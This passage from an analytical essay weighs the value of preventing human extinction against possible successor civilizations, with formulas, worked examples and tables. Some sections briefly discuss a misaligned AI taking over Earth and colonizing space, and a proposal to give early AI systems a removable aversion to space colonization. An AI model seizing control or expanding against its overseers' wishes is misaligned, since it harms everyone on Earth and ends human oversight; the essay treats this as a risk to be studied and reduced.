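In a footnote about intelligent ants, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that humans might be worse at coordination than such ants, and so more likely to build an uncontrolled AI, which might be an even worse outcome than an ant civilization. If, to use invented numbers, the ants' own values would lead to an outcome of −0.7, ours to −0.5, and an uncontrolled AI to −1, then a 10 percent chance of losing control would give the ants an average of −0.73, while a 50 percent chance would give humans −0.75. They think that such considerations need highly specific judgements and are probably not very robust. That is fair, but it also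 applies to any assumption that humans and their successors are equally likely to lose control.

### An AI that keeps aliens out

A pandemic that killed everyone would leave space open to other civilizations, while an AI that spread from Earth might occupy it first and keep them out. How much this difference matters depends on how those civilizations would use the space. Suppose a good human future is worth 1 and aliens would eventually take 64 percent of our share of space. If they used it as well as humans would, extinction by pandemic would lose only 0.36 of the far future's value. An AI that filled our whole share with nothing of value would lose all of it, nearly three times as much. If aliens did half as well as humans, the pandemic would lose 0.68 and the AI would be about one and a half times as bad. If they filled their part with misery, valued at −1 for a full share, the pandemic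 would lose 1.64 and the AI would do less harm.

The calculation assumes that the AI could hold its territory. It also assumes that the aliens control their own expansion, although they might have lost control to an AI themselves.

If aliens would do better than a misaligned AI, it makes sense to try to stop such an AI from expanding into space, even if nobody can stop it from taking over. Riché proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against colonizing space, which people could remove later if the systems turned out to accept correction. A takeover would still be a catastrophe for everyone on Earth, but it might leave the rest of the universe to aliens.

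## What the argument changes for pessimists and optimists

In a footnote, Brauner and Grosse-Holz work out how people should revise their view of preventing extinction once they accept that successors might colonize space and would probably do worse than humanity would. How much they should revise it, and sometimes in which direction, depends on how much good and how much harm they already expect from humanity's own future.

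### The formula

Let *V* be the value that human space colonization would create and *D* the disvalue, both as positive amounts. The human future is then worth *V − D*. Pessimists think *D* is larger than *V*, and optimists think *V* is larger than *D*.

If space stays empty after extinction, preventing extinction is also worth *V − D*. If successors colonize space with probability *p*, extinction is worth *p* times the net value of what they create. Successors who arrive later reach less territory, which lowers *p*, so a 50 percent chance of successors who would reach nine-tenths of our territory counts as 45 percent.

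Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect successors to care less than humans about creating what we value and reducing what we disvalue. They therefore assume that successors would create a lower ratio of value to disvalue, and multiply the human ratio by a number *r* between 0 and 1. If humans would create two units of value for every unit of disvalue and *r* is 0.5, successors would create equal amounts of each. They also expect successors' aims to have little to do with ours, which would make the total of value and disvalue smaller. A second number *a*, also between 0 and 1, gives this total as a fraction of the human total.

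Now write *R* for the human ratio *V/D*. The successors' ratio is *rR*, and their total is *a(V + D)*. Their value is *rR* times their disvalue, so the total is *rR + 1* times their disvalue. Dividing the total by *rR + 1* therefore gives their disvalue, and multiplying that by *rR − 1* gives their net value. With the probability included, this becomes

*value of extinction = p × a × (V + D) × (rR − 1) / (rR + 1)*

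Whether extinction is good or bad depends on whether *rR* is above or below 1. For a pessimist, *R* is already below 1 and multiplying by *r* can only lower it, so extinction is worse than an empty universe. For an optimist, extinction can be better or worse than an empty universe.

The derivation assumes that pessimists and optimists would rank possible futures in the same order and disagree only about which of them are better than nothing. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call this plausible but admit it may be false. Someone who cares only about suffering might prefer a galaxy of unfeeling alien machines to a mostly happy human one, and few optimists would agree.

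### Some worked examples

All the numbers here are invented, and *a* and *p* are 0.5 throughout. Suppose Ana, the pessimist, expects the human future to contain one unit of value and two of disvalue, for a net value of −1. With *r* at 0.5, successors would create 0.3 units of value and 1.2 of disvalue, for a net value of −0.9. There is a 50 percent chance of this, so extinction is worth −0.45 and preventing it is worth −1 + 0.45, or −0.55. Ana still objects to preventing extinction, but only about half as strongly as she did before counting successors.

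The successors' universe is slightly less bad for Ana than the human one because it contains only half as much that she cares about, even though its ratio is worse. The essay's main text says she should find it worse, but this holds only if *a* is high enough.

The table gives the value of preventing extinction for Ana, for Chris the optimist, and for two other people.

| Person | *V* | *D* | *r* | If space would stay empty | With possible successors |
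|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.55 |
| A milder pessimist | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.08 |
| Chris | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | +1 | +0.83 |
| Chris | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| Chris | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | +1 | +1.25 |
| A more hopeful optimist | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | +9 | +7.17 |

The milder pessimist thinks the human future is only slightly worse than nothing, so a modest chance that extinction would lead to something worse is enough to make them switch to favoring survival. With these numbers, the switch happens once *p* exceeds about 0.28.

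Chris's estimate stays the same when *r* is 0.5 because he then considers the successors' universe neutral. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use a similar case to show why the argument matters more to pessimists, but it is a special case, since Chris's estimate changes in his other two rows.

For an optimist, the prospect of successors strengthens the case for human survival only if *r* is below 1/*R*. For the more hopeful optimist, that threshold is 0.1, so the successors' ratio would have to be less than a tenth of ours. No optimist comes to oppose human survival in this model, however, because successors can never do better than humans.

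### The evenly divided person

Based on their own rough guesses about the inputs, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should view preventing extinction considerably more favourably than before, and that optimists should view it moderately less favourably. They infer that someone who thinks pessimism and optimism are about equally likely to be right should also view it more favourably.

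If this person gives Ana's and Chris's expectations a 50 percent chance each, the two estimates, −1 and +1, average to zero. If *r* is 1, successors have the same ratio as humans, and the estimates shrink to −0.75 and +0.75, which still average to zero. The average rises to about 0.07 if *r* is 0.8 and to about 0.23 if *r* is 0.5. The upward revision therefore comes entirely from *r* being below 1. If we know as little about how successors would compare with humans as Riché thinks, *r* should be close to 1 and the revision small.

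Ana and Chris also have equal amounts at stake, in opposite directions. Someone divided between Ana's expectations and those of the more hopeful optimist starts with an average of +4. With *r* at 0.5, this falls to about +3.3, although each view still has a 50 percent chance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves expect the better futures to contain more net value than the worse ones contain net disvalue. Someone who thinks this difference is large is in the same position as the divided person, and should still want to prevent extinction, but a little less than before.

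### When a pessimist changes sides

DiGiovanni's reply gives a simpler condition. Let *x* be the number of times worse colonization by successors would be than colonization by humans. If the human future is worth −1, extinction is worth −*px*, and a pessimist should favour survival only if

*x > 1/p*

If there were a 50 percent chance of successors, the successors would have to be more than twice as bad as humans, and if the chance were 10 percent, more than ten times as bad.

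In the essay's model, *x* depends on *R*, *r* and *a*. Ana's *x* is 0.9, so she would not change sides even if successors were certain to come. The milder pessimist's *x* is about 3.6, so a 28 percent chance of successors is enough for that pessimist to change sides.

For someone who gives value no weight at all, *V* and *R* are zero and the formula reduces to *x = a*. Changing *r* makes no difference, because multiplying a ratio of zero still gives zero. Only disvalue counts, and the model assumes that successors would create no more of it than humans would. Since *a* is at most 1, the argument makes preventing extinction look less bad to these most committed pessimists, but within the model it can never lead them to favour survival, however likely successors are.

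The argument can change the minds of pessimists who give value some weight, but only if their pessimism is fairly mild. With *a*, *p* and *r* all at 0.5, they must expect humanity to create at least 0.81 units of value for each unit of disvalue. Even if successors would create nothing of value (*r* = 0), this minimum falls only to 0.6.

The upper limit on *a* is open to doubt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz base it on the assumption that successors with unfamiliar aims would create less of everything we care about. But they also expect successors to care less about reducing disvalue, which could lead to more suffering in total. For someone who gives value no weight, the formula can represent that possibility only if *a* is above 1. If aliens would cause twice as much suffering as humans, for example, *a* would be 2 for this person, and a chance of successors above 50 percent would be enough to favour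 survival.

The same difficulty affects the essay's conclusion about AI. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that reducing the risk of extinction from misaligned AI is probably good even on the most sceptical moral view they can construct, because the AI would colonize space too. *p* would then be close to 1, and nothing would be lost to late arrival. But for someone who counts only disvalue, reducing this risk is good only if the AI would cause more disvalue than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote the formula for animals and extraterrestrials, so its limits need not apply to an AI, but their claim then needs separate evidence about how much suffering an AI would cause, which remains an open question.

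Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that part 2.1 should move pessimists towards favouring survival, but they don't claim it is enough to change their minds. DiGiovanni acknowledges this, and he doubts that the evidence robustly supports an *x* above 1/*p*, given how little anyone knows about either number.

### What it means for priorities

Finnveden makes a similar calculation in terms of territory. Let *h* be the value of a unit of space in human hands and *n* its value in the hands of another civilization. If others would eventually take 64 percent of our share anyway, as his simulation suggests, the value of a surviving humanity is

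*space humanity would claim × chance of surviving to claim it × (h − 0.64n)*

For an optimist, the figures are the same as in the earlier pandemic example. If aliens would do as much good as we would, preventing extinction is worth 36 percent of what it would be worth if space otherwise stayed empty. This rises to 68 percent if they would do half as much good, and to 164 percent if they would do as much harm as we would do good.

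Work that makes the human future better keeps its full value in all these cases, because it improves what humans do with their territory whether or not others would have wanted it. Finnveden puts spreading good values in this group, along with AI alignment, since an unaligned AI would probably colonize space as well. Preventing pandemics and nuclear war does not belong in this group, because it mainly raises the chance that humanity survives.

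Suppose, as an invented example, that a grant for pandemic prevention would do twice as much good as the same grant for alignment if space would otherwise stay empty. If aliens are as good as us, the pandemic grant does only 0.72 times as much good as the alignment grant, so alignment is the better choice. If they are half as good, the pandemic grant does 1.36 times as much good and is still better. Finnveden expects the correction to have a small effect on how people divide their efforts between long-term causes, and doubts that it would change anyone's mind about whether to focus on the long term.

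For a pessimist, both *h* and *n* are negative. Finnveden writes that human colonization could be a net gain if alien colonization would be more than 1.4 times as bad. But his own figure of 0.64 gives a threshold of about 1.56 (1/0.64). He may have calculated 1.4 from the rounder share of about 70 percent in his summary.

The threshold depends heavily on the share that successors would take. The table uses the estimates already described, including the invented 30 percent chance that another species from Earth would replace us.

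| Assumption about successors | Share they would take | Value an optimist keeps if they are as good as us | How many times worse they must be for a pessimist to change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens very unlikely, no other Earth species | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| Aliens very unlikely, perhaps another Earth species | 31% | 69% | 3.2 |
| Finnveden's simulation | 64% | 36% | 1.56 |
| Finnveden's simulation, perhaps another Earth species | 75% | 25% | 1.33 |
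| Best guess from Cook's model | 84% | 16% | 1.19 |

A pessimist who thinks successors would be twice as bad as humans should favour human survival in the bottom three rows but not in the top two. The difference comes from guesses about evolution and the choice of theory for reasoning about our own existence, not from how good or bad humanity is.

The calculation assumes that twice as much space is twice as valuable. Someone who values humanity's first thousand galaxies much more than the next thousand would need a different formula.

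### The argument's weight in the essay

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that, on the most sceptical view, targeted work against extinction probably looks "somewhat unexciting or neutral", though they are very uncertain. On this view, the threat of worse successors ranks third of four considerations in favour of survival.

The possibility of relieving existing disvalue ranks higher, apparently with good reason. It can in principle make survival worthwhile for someone who counts only disvalue, which the argument about successors can't do within Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model. In a calculation they describe as wild guesses, they suppose a 20 percent chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about, and that future agents would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving disvalue there. They also suppose that these agents would spend 40 times as much in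 line with our reflected preferences as against them. On these assumptions, humanity would relieve about twice as much disvalue as it created. They call this an upper bound, since the disvalue might run out. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1 instead of 40 to 1, in which case humanity would create about twice as much disvalue as it relieved.

Writers who give special priority to suffering have reached different conclusions, which Brauner and Grosse-Holz list in a footnote. Lukas Gloor thinks most work against extinction other than AI alignment is unpromising from this perspective. David Pearce stresses that only humans or their superintelligent successors could end the cruelties of nature. Tomasik no longer supports efforts to reduce existential risks other than those from AI.

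None of this means that pessimists should try to cause human extinction. DiGiovanni firmly rejects trying to do so because it would betray people with other values, discredit the cause of reducing suffering, and could cause a catastrophe that humanity survives. Tomasik recommends a compromise in which those who want to reduce suffering let others pursue their hopes for space in exchange for stronger safeguards against suffering there. He would rather make any intergalactic future more humane than ensure that there is one.

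Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that part 2 as a whole has "little impact" for people who were already optimistic. Optimists should still favour survival, but the argument has more effect on how much they should be willing to give up for it. An optimist who accepts Finnveden's 64 percent and expects aliens to do as well as humans should value the long-term benefits of preventing extinction at about a third of the original estimate.
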